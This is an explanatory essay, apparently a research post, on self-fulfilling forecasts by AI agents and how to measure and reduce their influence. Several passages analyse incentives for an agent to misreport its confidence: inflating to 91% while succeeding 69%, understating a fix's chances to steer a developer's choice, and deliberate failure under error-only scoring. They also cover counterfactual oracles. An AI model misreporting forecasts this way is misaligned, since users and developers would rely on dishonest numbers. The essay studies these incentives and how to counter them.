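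Training on recorded attempts avoids this problem because a new forecast cannot change an old result. Hathidara also trained agents this way. On the shopping task, six calibration rewards produced similar AUROCs, from 0.82 to 0.88. One of these rewards, absolute error, is not a proper scoring rule. But AUROC depends only on how forecasts rank, so this result doesn't show that an improper rule would produce honest probabilities.

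Another option is to score only the forecast's error and ignore how predictable the result was. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate this from two or more attempts that follow the same forecast. If a share s of n attempts succeed, the estimated error is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The second term subtracts the part of the gap that luck would produce on average. For example, if an agent forecasts 70% and succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, the estimate is 0.010 − 0.027, or −0.017. A single estimate can be negative, but the average over many sets of attempts equals the true squared error. An honest agent therefore gets the best possible average score, even with only two attempts per forecast. Training that already makes several attempts at each task would only need to start them all from the same forecast.

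If several forecasts would be accurate, as with the bank-run function, the starting forecast and the details of training determine which one stop-gradient training reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than letting an AI choose among accurate forecasts to improve its score. However, an agent trained this way to forecast its own success could get stuck at a low success rate.

Scoring only the error doesn't settle the choice either, since every accurate forecast has an error of zero. It also doesn't discourage deliberate failure, because an agent that forecasts 0% and then fails has no error. Developers could add a reward for success, but then the agent would again gain by misreporting. With p* at 60%, α at 0.3 and a reward of 1 for success minus the squared error, the agent scores highest on average by reporting about 91%, though it succeeds only about 69% of the time.

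## If confidence raises the chance of success, how confident should an agent be?

An agent should report its actual chance of success whenever other people rely on the number, even if more confidence would help it succeed. If only the agent uses the forecast, the best forecast in a simple economic model is somewhat overconfident, but less so than those of several current agents. Philosophers came to the question through a case in which any forecast the agent makes would turn out to be accurate, so evidence gives it no reason to prefer one over another.

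### A leap across a chasm

In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, the philosopher William James imagines a climber in the Alps whose only way out is a dangerous leap. The climber has never made such a leap and has no evidence about whether it will work. A confident climber jumps well, while a doubtful one hesitates, tires and falls. James concludes that the climber is wise to believe the leap will succeed.

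Hilary Greaves gave a precise version of the example in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his degree of belief that he will succeed. If he is 20% confident, he has a 20% chance. The response function is f(p) = p, so α is 1 and every forecast is a fixed point.

Even if Bob knows all of this, evidence doesn't determine how confident he should be. Suppose he repeatedly adjusts his confidence towards whatever looks most accurate given his current belief. If he starts at 35%, he thinks he has a 35% chance of success, so he doesn't expect changing his confidence to improve his score under a proper scoring rule. The same is true wherever he starts, so this method permits every degree of confidence.

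Bob could instead count the effect of his belief on the result. His expected Brier loss is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at both 0% and 100%. His forecast is now most accurate at either extreme, and he has only a practical reason to prefer 100%, because he wants to reach the other side.

Few real agents are in Bob's position. If p* is 60% and α is 0.3, only a forecast of 60% is accurate, although complete confidence would raise the chance of success to 72%. This agent therefore has a practical reason to hold an inaccurate belief, whereas Bob uses practical reasons only to choose among accurate ones. James's example does not distinguish the two cases, and holding an inaccurate belief for practical reasons is much harder to defend.

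### Believing for a purpose

The usual objection to James is that the benefit of holding a belief is not evidence that it is true. If someone offered you a million dollars to believe that a coin will land heads, you would have a reason to want to believe it, but heads would be no more likely.

James replied to this kind of objection in *The Will to Believe and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897). He defended believing more than the evidence supports only when the choice is important and unavoidable and evidence cannot settle it. The climber meets these conditions. A coding agent usually doesn't, because it can decline the task and developers can check how it has done on similar bugs.

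One can also reply that the coin is a bad comparison, since Bob's belief affects his leap but believing in heads does not affect the coin. Whatever Bob believes, his evidence will support it once he believes it, so he never has to ignore anything he knows.

But if Bob may choose a belief for its effect on accuracy, so may other agents, and this can have odd results. In another of Greaves's examples, Charlie has conclusive evidence that her colleague is guilty of embezzlement. He predicts her beliefs very reliably, and the more strongly she believes in his guilt, the more likely he is to have scrambled some files she needs. If she is certain of his guilt, he has scrambled them and she can only guess whether each statement in them is true, at an expected Brier loss of 0.25 per statement. If she is certain of his innocence, she has a loss of 1 on that belief but none on the files, because he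 has left them intact. If the files contain more than four statements, she would be more accurate overall by believing something she knows to be false.

Most people would call that irrational, so a belief can't be justified merely because it promotes accuracy. This objection doesn't apply to Bob's case because he never has to believe anything against his evidence, whereas the agent with an α of 0.3 would have to.

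### Choosing among accurate beliefs

Abram Demski's fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT (2023), applies this distinction to choice in general. The agent starts with beliefs about what would happen if it adopted each possible set of probabilities. For a single forecast, these beliefs are its estimate of the response function. The agent rules out every forecast that would be inaccurate if adopted, then picks the remaining one with the best expected outcome.

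Ordinary actions fit the same pattern. Suppose a robot's motor turns on exactly when the robot assigns a probability above 75% to the motor turning on. Certainty that the motor will run and certainty that it won't would both be accurate, so the robot adopts whichever belief is more useful. It doesn't need a separate list of possible actions.

Here are four rules applied to the agent with an α of 0.3, to Bob, and to the earlier bank-run curve with its several resting points:

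| Rule | p* = 60%, α = 0.3 | Bob's leap | Bank-run curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any accurate forecast | 60% | Anything | 10%, 60% or 90% |
| Lowest Brier loss | 67.5% | 0% or 100% | 100% |
| FixDT, if the agent wants success | 60% | 100% | 90% |
| Highest chance of success | 100% | 100% | 100% |

FixDT lets Bob be certain but does not let the first agent exaggerate. On the bank-run curve, a forecast of 100% would succeed about 95% of the time, so FixDT gives up a little success to keep the forecast accurate. It does let an agent choose between self-consistent beliefs. *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of an agent that thinks it is competent, and so may work to improve and become competent, while one that thinks it is incompetent may not bother.

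Demski's own main doubt is whether an agent could learn which forecasts are accurate. Suppose an agent on the bank-run curve forecasts 10% and wrongly believes that no other forecast would be accurate. It succeeds 10% of the time, which fits both the true curve and the agent's mistaken version of it, so experience never corrects the mistake. Forecasting 90% would reveal the mistake, but FixDT doesn't let the agent make a forecast it believes is inaccurate.

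One answer is that every learner has this problem with things it never tries. Nobody has tested every strange action that might turn out to have wonderful results. Another answer is to settle for the fixed points that attract nearby forecasts, here 10% and 90%, since an agent can learn those from experience. Demski objects that an attracting point can be terrible and a repelling one wonderful. In Bob's case no point attracts or repels, so experience would be little help to him.

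This is a serious problem for an agent learning alone, but a less serious one for its developers, who can write any forecast into a transcript and see what happens.

### When some overconfidence pays

Economists have asked directly whether inaccurate confidence can be worth having. Compte and Postlewaite (2004), in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, describe a lawyer who accepts or declines a series of cases. The chance of winning a case is

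ρ = κ(φ)ρ₀

where ρ₀ is the chance with full confidence, φ is the share of remembered cases that the lawyer won, and κ rises with φ to a maximum of 1. The lawyer dismisses some losses as flukes and forgets them, and so becomes overconfident without noticing. This makes the lawyer argue better but also take on cases that are not worth the trouble.

Compte and Postlewaite prove that some overconfidence always improves long-run results if confidence helps performance at all. Slight overconfidence improves the odds in every case the lawyer takes. It changes the decision to take a case only when the case was close to breaking even, and there a wrong choice does little harm.

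The same trade-off is easy to calculate for an agent. Suppose that p* is 60% and α is 0.2, where α now covers only tasks that the agent attempts. A success earns a dollar, and the cost of an attempt is equally likely to be anything from nothing to a dollar. The agent attempts a task whenever its forecast, in cents, is above the cost. With an accurate forecast it earns $18 per 100 tasks offered. The table shows how this changes with higher forecasts:

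| Forecast | Success rate | Gain on tasks it would attempt anyway | Gain on extra tasks worth attempting | Loss on tasks not worth attempting | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | $1.20 | $0.02 | $0.32 | +$0.90 |
| 80% | 64% | $2.40 | $0.08 | $1.28 | +$1.20 |
| 90% | 66% | $3.60 | $0.18 | $2.88 | +$0.90 |
| 100% | 68% | $4.80 | $0.32 | $5.12 | 0 |

Going from 10 points of exaggeration to 20 doubles the gain in performance but quadruples the loss from bad choices. The best forecast is 80%, and a forecast of 100% does no better than an accurate one. To stay 80% confident while winning 64% of the time, Compte and Postlewaite's lawyer would have to forget 20 of every 36 losses.

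In this example, the best forecast is p*(1 − α)/(1 − 2α), as long as α is below 0.5 and the result is at most 100%. When α is 0.1, the best forecast is 67.5%, and the extra profit is only about 23 cents per 100 tasks. With the same α, a forecast of 80% would lose 40 cents.

With α at 0.2, the best amount of overconfidence is 16 points in this example and at most 20 for any p*. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts on terminal tasks were about 40 points too high, so lower forecasts would probably lead to better choices unless confidence helps the model a great deal. However, these limits depend on the assumed costs, and nobody has measured α for that model.

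It is also unclear whether the mechanism in Compte and Postlewaite's model exists in AI agents. They describe nerves, such as shaking hands and shallow breathing, that a person cannot consciously control. Even for people, they say only about half of the studies they cite support a link with past results. Other studies changed people's mood. In one, Dutch volunteers who watched clips of their football team's 1988 championship win reacted faster than volunteers who watched a film of an execution, but this is weak evidence about confidence in a task.

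*A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* compared US college debaters' predictions with their results. The theory implies that debaters' predictions should get more precise with experience, while their average optimism need not shrink. The study reports some support for this. But optimism could last for other reasons, and the comparison does not show that optimism helped anyone win.

### Confidence as motivation

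Confidence can also matter because it gets people to start work. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) models people who give too much weight to immediate effort and so put off work that they would want their future selves to do.

Suppose a project takes effort worth $30 and pays $100 if it succeeds. Beforehand, a person wants to do it if the chance of success is above 30%. When it's time to work, the effort feels greater, and the person works only if the chance is above 50%. Suppose also that the person's chance of success is 25%, 45% or 95%, depending on ability, and that each is equally likely. Someone who doesn't know which it is expects 55%, does the work and gains $25 on average, counting the effort as $30. Someone who finds out works only at 95% and gains about $21.67 on average, because finding out prevents an expected loss of $5 at 25% but also gives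 up an expected gain of $15 at 45%.

In this example nobody holds a false belief, since 55% is correct on average. Bénabou and Tirole also model people who can suppress bad news but know that they tend to do so. These people can't fully trust their memories of good news, so even someone who received only good news has some doubt.

The benefit of confidence disappears when ability can replace effort. If a test is pass or fail, someone who feels sure of passing may put in less effort. Agents often work on pass-or-fail tasks, such as fixing a bug until the project's tests pass.

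An AI agent may not share the human tendency to put off work, but training that penalizes long runs could still make it stop sooner than its user wants. Developers could correct that by changing the penalty, which would be safer than teaching the agent to overestimate its chances of success.

### Does believing in oneself help people?

The psychologist Albert Bandura made self-efficacy central to the study of motivation. Bénabou and Tirole quote his description of beliefs in one's own efficacy as "the key factor of human agency". In a 1998 meta-analysis, Stajkovic and Luthans found that people with higher self-efficacy tend to perform better at work.

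That correlation may arise because able people have good reason to be confident. Researchers can partly control for this by following the same person over time. Vancouver and Gullekson's summary of this work is that the relationship within a person tends to be weakly negative or absent. Sitzmann and Yeo's 2013 meta-analysis likewise found self-efficacy to be more a product of past performance than a cause of later performance.

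In *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) experimentally raised some students' self-efficacy, or confidence in their own ability, at an analytic game. Those students did worse in the next round. The researchers explain this with control theory, in which people work to close the gap between where they are and where they want to be. On this account, more confident students feel closer to the goal and see less need to work.

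Vancouver and Gullekson report an experiment in which higher self-efficacy lowered motivation and the quality of the work, but people took on more tasks, apparently because they put less effort into each one. Similarly, when Gemma was steered towards confidence, it answered more questions but got a lower share of them right. Working less on each task may be sensible if the time saved goes to other tasks that need it.

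*Miscalibration of self-efficacy and academic performance* found that students who underestimated themselves did better on similar later tasks than accurate or overconfident students. It concludes that self-efficacy is not a self-fulfilling prophecy. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. High achievers in the study tended to underestimate themselves and low achievers to overestimate themselves, so ability may explain much of the difference in later results.

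So the human evidence gives no general reason to make an agent more confident. Confidence seems to help people most in deciding to attempt something, and least once they are doing work that needs care. An agent that already accepts most tasks would therefore gain little from more confidence, and could do worse on tasks that need care.

### When others rely on the forecast

The economic models assume that the person who holds the belief also makes the choices, but users of AI agents make choices too. Suppose an engineer has a 70% chance of fixing a bug and charges the same price as the agent in the table. If the agent forecasts 80%, the user picks the agent, which succeeds 64% of the time. If the agent had accurately forecast 60%, the user would have picked the engineer. Although optimism makes the agent four points more likely to succeed, it makes the user six points less likely to get the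 bug fixed.

Users who notice a steady exaggeration may correct for it. Demski imagines a news network whose reports of likely bank runs cause more of them, so its executives cut every forecast by 10%. Viewers notice and add the 10% back. The lower forecasts then no longer calm viewers, and they can't be taken at face value either. An agent's exaggeration would be harder to correct for, because it differs between models and tasks.

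Accuracy alone is not enough, however. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that self-fulfilling predictions get little scrutiny because people rarely question a forecast that came true. When several forecasts would be accurate, the agent or its developers should therefore say so and aim for the one with the best outcome, which they can do without misleading anyone.

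### Can an agent be confident and still report accurately?

An agent could in principle get the benefit of confidence without the bad choices by keeping the attitude that motivates it separate from the probability it reports. Compte and Postlewaite remark in a footnote that a person who could hold two somewhat contradictory beliefs at once would clearly be better off.

Suppose one copy of the agent in the table does the work with complete confidence and succeeds 68% of the time. A second copy decides which tasks to accept, and the first never sees its forecasts. The second copy's accurate forecast is 68%, because it is predicting how the confident copy will do. Together they earn about $23 per 100 tasks offered, compared with $19.20 for the best single forecast and $18 for an accurate single forecast.

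This arrangement is not contradictory, because no single copy holds both beliefs. Self-deception in people seems paradoxical because the same person must both know something and not know it. Bénabou and Tirole avoid the paradox by treating a person as a series of selves over time, so that an earlier self knows what a later self forgets. Developers can separate the beliefs more simply in an AI system, by giving its copies different text.

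Keeping a realistic forecast separate from motivational confidence is much harder for a single copy that has both numbers in its context. Compte and Postlewaite suggest that people who correct for their own optimism may start to remember their failures and lose the benefit of confidence, and an agent that reads its own realistic forecast might do the same. Motivation can also affect the forecast, as when encouraging prompts raised GPT-3.5's reported self-efficacy.

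Even with two copies, the one doing the work still decides whether to run another test and when to announce that it has finished. If it is certain of success, it has no reason to check anything. The false belief that was meant to help could therefore cause the carelessness that makes α negative.

A safer way to separate the two is to motivate the agent with instructions about how to work. Whether more work is worthwhile depends on how much it would raise the chance of success, not on how high that chance already is. Suppose an hour of work costs $5, success is worth $100, and the hour would raise the chance from 20% to 30%. The agent should do the work because it adds $10 of expected value, even though failure remains likely. If the hour would raise the chance only from 90% to 91%, the agent should stop, because the work would add only $1.

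An agent can honestly forecast a 20% chance of success and still follow an instruction to test every patch and try three approaches before giving up. Such an instruction works when confidence affects results through choices that developers can specify. If merely reading "20%" makes a model write worse code, the instruction may not prevent that, and a copy of the model that isn't doing the task should make the forecast.

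## How can the influence of a forecast be measured and reduced?

Researchers could measure a forecast's influence by giving an agent randomly chosen forecasts and comparing how often it succeeds with each. No published study appears to have done this with numerical forecasts on agent tasks. Developers can reduce the influence by hiding the forecast from the agent, but then the agent can't use it to choose tasks or plan its work.

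### Why accurate forecasts prove nothing

Easy tasks produce both high confidence and success. Suppose an agent forecasts 90% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, and both forecasts are accurate. The forecasts may have no influence (α = 0). But the record also fits an α of 0.5, if the success rate is half the forecast plus 45 points on easy tasks and half the forecast plus 10 points on hard ones. The two explanations differ only about forecasts that the agent never made:

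| Strength of influence | Easy task, forecast 90% | Hard task, forecast 20% | Easy task, if the forecast were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| α = 0.5 | 90% | 20% | 70% |

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that if the features of a case completely determine the forecast, data on cases, forecasts and results cannot in general show the forecast's effect, however much data there is. The paper also proves that random variation in the forecast solves this problem.

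Language models provide some of this variation because their forecasts for the same task often differ between runs. If the agent writes its forecast before any reasoning, chance alone determines whether a run starts with 60% or 70%, so researchers can compare the two groups. If the agent reasons first, a good idea may raise both its forecast and its chance of success. Natural variation also covers only the forecasts that the agent makes, so an agent that always forecasts between 60% and 70% provides no evidence about the effect of a 20% forecast.

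### A randomized experiment

Researchers would choose tasks with automatic tests and run the same agent on each task several times. Before each run, they would insert a forecast of 20% or 80%, chosen at random, into the agent's context, worded as if the agent had just made it. The agent would have to attempt every task.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 40% of runs after seeing 20% and in 46% after seeing 80%. Then

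α = (0.46 − 0.40)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.1

If the response function is a straight line, these results also imply that p*, the accurate forecast, is about 42%.

Researchers would need about 1,065 runs with each forecast, or about 2,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the 95% interval for α would be roughly 0.03 to 0.17. If α were 0.05, detecting its effect would take four times as many runs.

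Comparing runs of the same task under different forecasts reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. If half the tasks succeed about 10% of the time and the other half about 76%, around 600 runs per forecast would be enough. Researchers should also include forecasts such as 50% and 95%, since with only two forecasts they can't tell whether an agent both gives up at low confidence and grows careless at high confidence.

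The agent may not believe the forecast in its context. To check, researchers could copy the transcript early in the run, have the agent make a new forecast in the copy, and then discard the copy. Suppose the new forecasts differ by only 20 points, although the assigned ones differed by 60. The six-point difference in success then implies that α is 0.3 (6/20) for the agent's believed forecast, compared with 0.1 (6/60) for the assigned one. The higher estimate assumes that the assigned forecast affects the work only through the agent's belief. Researchers could also use activation steering to change a model's confidence, as Kumaran and colleagues did.

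### Separating choice, work and wording

Requiring the agent to attempt every task isolates the forecast's effect on its work. A second version of the experiment, in which the agent may decline tasks, would also include the effect on its choices. Suppose the agent attempts 50% of tasks after seeing a forecast of 20%, and 90% after seeing a forecast of 80%, and its success rates on attempted tasks are still 40% and 46%. It then succeeds on 20% and about 41% of all the tasks offered, which makes α about 0.36. The effect on the work contributes only 0.05 to 0.09 of that 0.36, because the six-point gain applies only to the tasks attempted, which are 50% to 90% of those offered. The effect on choices contributes the rest.

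Researchers should calculate an agent's success rate over all the tasks offered, because declining hard tasks raises its success rate on the tasks it accepts. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* similarly separated the choice to answer from accuracy by including an optional "I don't know" response.

A forecast can also have effects unrelated to its meaning. Even irrelevant text can raise a model's confidence, as Rodionov and colleagues found, so the experiment needs several comparisons:

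| Text in the agent's context | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | How the agent does without a forecast |
| A neutral note of the same length | The effect of adding any text |
| "20%" or "80%" as the chance of success on this task | The effect of the forecast |
| The same numbers about an unrelated task | The effect of the numbers themselves |
| "One in five" or "four in five" | Whether the effect depends on the exact wording |

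*Feedback That Backfires* used similar controls to study why small agents repeat failed actions. It replaced the agent's own failure with an unrelated one, and compared error messages with neutral messages of the same length. The wording still had an effect when length was held constant.

The first row matters because asking for a forecast might change the work. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking models for their confidence did not change their accuracy on eight tasks. It also found that the tone of a prompt can raise stated confidence without a matching rise in the model's internal probabilities. A higher stated forecast is therefore weak evidence that an agent's underlying confidence has changed.

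### The closest published experiments

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, came close to this design by adding the same discouraging text to many different tasks, so task difficulty could not explain the text's effect. The text began "This task is likely too difficult for you" and added that there was no point in trying hard. When the five models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could choose between two tasks, they strongly avoided the discouraged one. When they had to do it, they wrote shorter answers, and a language model grader gave those answers lower marks for effort and quality.

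This is good evidence that discouraging text can affect both choice and work. But the models may have been following the suggestion not to try hard, regardless of how well they expected to do. The text also gave no probability, and the researchers had a language model grade the work instead of using tests with right and wrong results. Encouraging texts consistently raised the models' reported motivation but had mixed effects on their work. If forecasts act similarly, α would be above zero for low forecasts and close to zero for high ones.

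Random assignment has also worked for measuring how an agent's memory affects its choices. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) randomly assigned a success or failure to a scripted earlier run and had a model write a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then read the lesson and chose between two tools. The assigned outcome shifted this choice by about 18 percentage points, but by only 4 points when the log included a note that failures were independent. This study, too, measured only the choice and not the quality of the work that followed.

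### Detecting influence in a running system

Developers can run an easier version of the experiment on a system that already has users. They could randomly raise or lower each forecast by ten points before the agent sees it, and record the original forecast, the altered one and the result. Raised and lowered forecasts would differ by 20 points instead of 60, so detecting an α of 0.1 would take about 19,000 runs. That is too many for most research projects, but not for a busy service. The result would apply only to changes of about this size.

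If the software uses a cutoff, developers may be able to measure the influence of forecasts without altering any. Suppose the software requests a human review when a forecast is below 70%. Tasks with forecasts of 69% and 71% should be almost equally difficult, so a large gap between their success rates probably comes from the review. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn that such comparisons are reliable only near the cutoff.

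Forecasts can also change which tasks arrive, since users may send more database repairs to an agent that is confident about them. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of influence performative drift and introduces a test for it called CheckerBoard. The test divides cases into groups, gives every case in a group the same prediction, and swaps the groups' predictions at regular intervals. If a kind of case becomes more common while it receives one prediction and less common after the swap, the predictions are probably the cause.

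CheckerBoard detected strong influence reliably in most simulations. It gave false alarms in up to 20% of simulations without any influence, a high rate for a test with a 1% significance threshold. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases were fraud. It also performed poorly when another model's predictions had already pushed the system into a stable state, because the mix of cases had stopped changing.

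A standard detector that looks for rising error rates found nothing in any of these simulations, because self-fulfilling predictions can make a model more accurate. CheckerBoard avoids this problem, but only by deliberately giving some cases wrong predictions. The researchers had no real-world data with known performative drift, so how well CheckerBoard works in practice is unknown.

### Forecasts the agent never sees

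A forecast cannot affect an agent's work if neither the agent nor anyone who could intervene sees it in time. The simplest way to ensure this is to ask for the forecast in a separate prompt, as Barkan and colleagues did with their Python problems. During a longer task, developers can copy the transcript, ask for a forecast in the copy and then delete the copy, though this requires processing the transcript again.

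The copy can also be asked about effort or ability instead of confidence. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), 12 models answered questions from 38 tasks and then rated themselves in several ways. Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best rating had an AUROC about 0.10 higher than confidence for commercial models and about 0.08 higher for open ones.

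A separate forecaster doesn't have to be a language model. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) trained a small classifier on an agent's past results, and the classifier's forecasts were well calibrated on two benchmarks. The paper left out the household tasks of ALFWorld because their difficulty depends on the layout of the rooms, which isn't in the task description. Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried (2026), in *Agent psychometrics*, use more information, including the code repository and the tests, and describe the agent by its language model and the software around it.

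Another option is a linear probe, which calculates a forecast as a weighted sum of the model's activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) applied probes after a model had read a problem but before it wrote anything. For GPT-OSS-20B, more reasoning raised accuracy on maths problems from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76. On coding problems, the linear probe reached 0.91 for one small model, but a simple model based on word frequencies reached 0.86. Much of what the probe detected was therefore probably the kind of problem.

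A forecast made after the work is over can use the whole run without affecting it. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) do this in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. HTC summarizes these probabilities in 48 measurements, such as how they change between steps and how stable they are within a step. A simple statistical model, trained on earlier runs, turns the measurements into a forecast.

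HTC generally did better than the agent's stated confidence across eight benchmarks of factual questions, reasoning and tool use. The table shows three of them, with the stated confidence first and HTC's forecast second:

| Benchmark | Calibration error | Brier loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 → 0.068 | 0.196 → 0.140 | 0.655 → 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 → 0.102 | 0.523 → 0.213 | 0.593 → 0.706 |
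| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 → 0.031 | 0.531 → 0.090 | 0.614 → 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, HTC ranked the answers only slightly better than stated confidence did. Most of its improvement there came from much lower forecasts on a test the agent usually failed.

HTC needs access to token probabilities, which some companies do not provide, and a set of graded runs on similar tasks. When the researchers trained it on one reasoning benchmark and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, its calibration error was 0.50 instead of 0.03. Training on seven benchmarks worked better. Its calibration error on the eighth, GAIA, which tests planning and tool use, was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a version trained on GAIA itself, although that version ranked the runs better. HTC's forecasts also come too late to help an agent decide whether to start a task.

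None of these methods removes an unstated estimate inside the agent, which may still lead it to give up.

### Scoring only unread forecasts

People sometimes need to read a forecast before the result is known, and what they do next may change the result. Developers can still avoid rewarding the forecaster for this influence. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", which is scored only when nobody has read its answer. Software hides a small, random share of the answers and scores them once the results are known. People can read the rest, but the oracle gets no reward for those.

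The oracle then scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to confirm that this removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, because what happens when people read the answer no longer affects the score. Answers that people do read can still influence the result, so they may be wrong.

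Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate this with an oracle that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the prediction, the profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, the oracle learns to predict 6, but the profit is 7.8 if people read that prediction. The prediction would have to be 10.5 to be accurate when people read it.

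The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only on hidden answers. If the software hides one answer in 20, collecting 1,000 scored results takes 20,000 questions. When an answer is hidden, someone must still carry out the task, without asking a second oracle. If they asked one, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that hides answers only in the system's model of the world, so people can read every real answer.

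An agent's forecast counts as unread only if the agent itself can't read it, so developers would have to delete the forecast from the agent's transcript or get it from a copy of the agent.

### Trying some options at random

Hiding a forecast from an agent doesn't remove the forecast's influence if it determines what the agent does. In the earlier example, a rewrite would fix a bug 50% of the time and a quick patch would fix it 25% of the time. The agent scored better by understating the rewrite's chances so that the developer picked the patch.

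Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the developer always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats the options alike can fully prevent dishonest forecasts. Chen and Kash showed the following year that honest forecasts require every option to have some chance of being chosen, as *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) recounts. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that the problem is difficult because the developer makes only one choice, so only one of the forecasts can be scored against a result.

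Suppose the developer picks the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. The score is the Brier loss for the chosen option divided by the probability of choosing it, so a result from the option with the lower forecast counts 19 times as much as one from the other. This weighting exactly offsets how rarely that option is chosen, so the agent's expected loss is the sum of the expected losses on both forecasts. That sum is about 0.44 if the agent is honest and 0.53 if it reports 20% for the rewrite, so lying no longer reduces its expected loss.

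The drawback is that the developer sometimes uses the worse fix, which lowers the success rate from 50% to 48.75%. Choosing it only 1% of the time would lower the rate by only a quarter of a point, but the agent would have to learn from rare results with very large weights. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that the developer can randomize over fewer options when there are two or more competing forecasters. One method is to pick a forecaster at random and follow its preferred option.

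The same weighting can correct an agent's record of declined tasks. If the agent attempts a random 5% of the tasks it would otherwise decline, each result is weighted to represent 20 such tasks. These attempts serve the same purpose as exploration, but because their probability is known, developers can also estimate how the other declined tasks would have gone.

### What an agent loses without its forecast

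An agent that can't use forecasts to choose tasks must attempt everything, decline everything or choose blindly. Suppose it succeeds at 80% of one kind of task and 20% of another, the two kinds are equally common, and it wins a dollar for each success and loses a dollar for each failure. Attempting everything earns nothing on average. With accurate forecasts, the agent would attempt only the first kind and earn an average of $30 per 100 tasks offered. If it mistook a fifth of each kind for the other, it would still earn $18. If its forecasts were accurate but it also attempted a random 5% of the tasks it would otherwise decline, it would earn $28.50. Randomizing a few decisions therefore costs much less than not using forecasts to choose tasks at all.

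A separate forecaster can choose the model instead. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to decide which of several models should handle each maths problem, and on one benchmark this matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. The forecast then doesn't change how the chosen model works, but it still affects the result by determining which model is used.

Hiding a forecast from an agent also prevents the agent from responding to a low one by running more tests or asking for help. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that if a school's early-warning system works, its predictions of dropout should help prevent the dropouts they predict. An agent's forecast can be useful in the same way. If a forecast of 30% leads an agent to test its work more carefully and succeed half the time, the forecast is 20 points too low. Hiding the forecast might make it accurate, but only by lowering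 the success rate to 30%.
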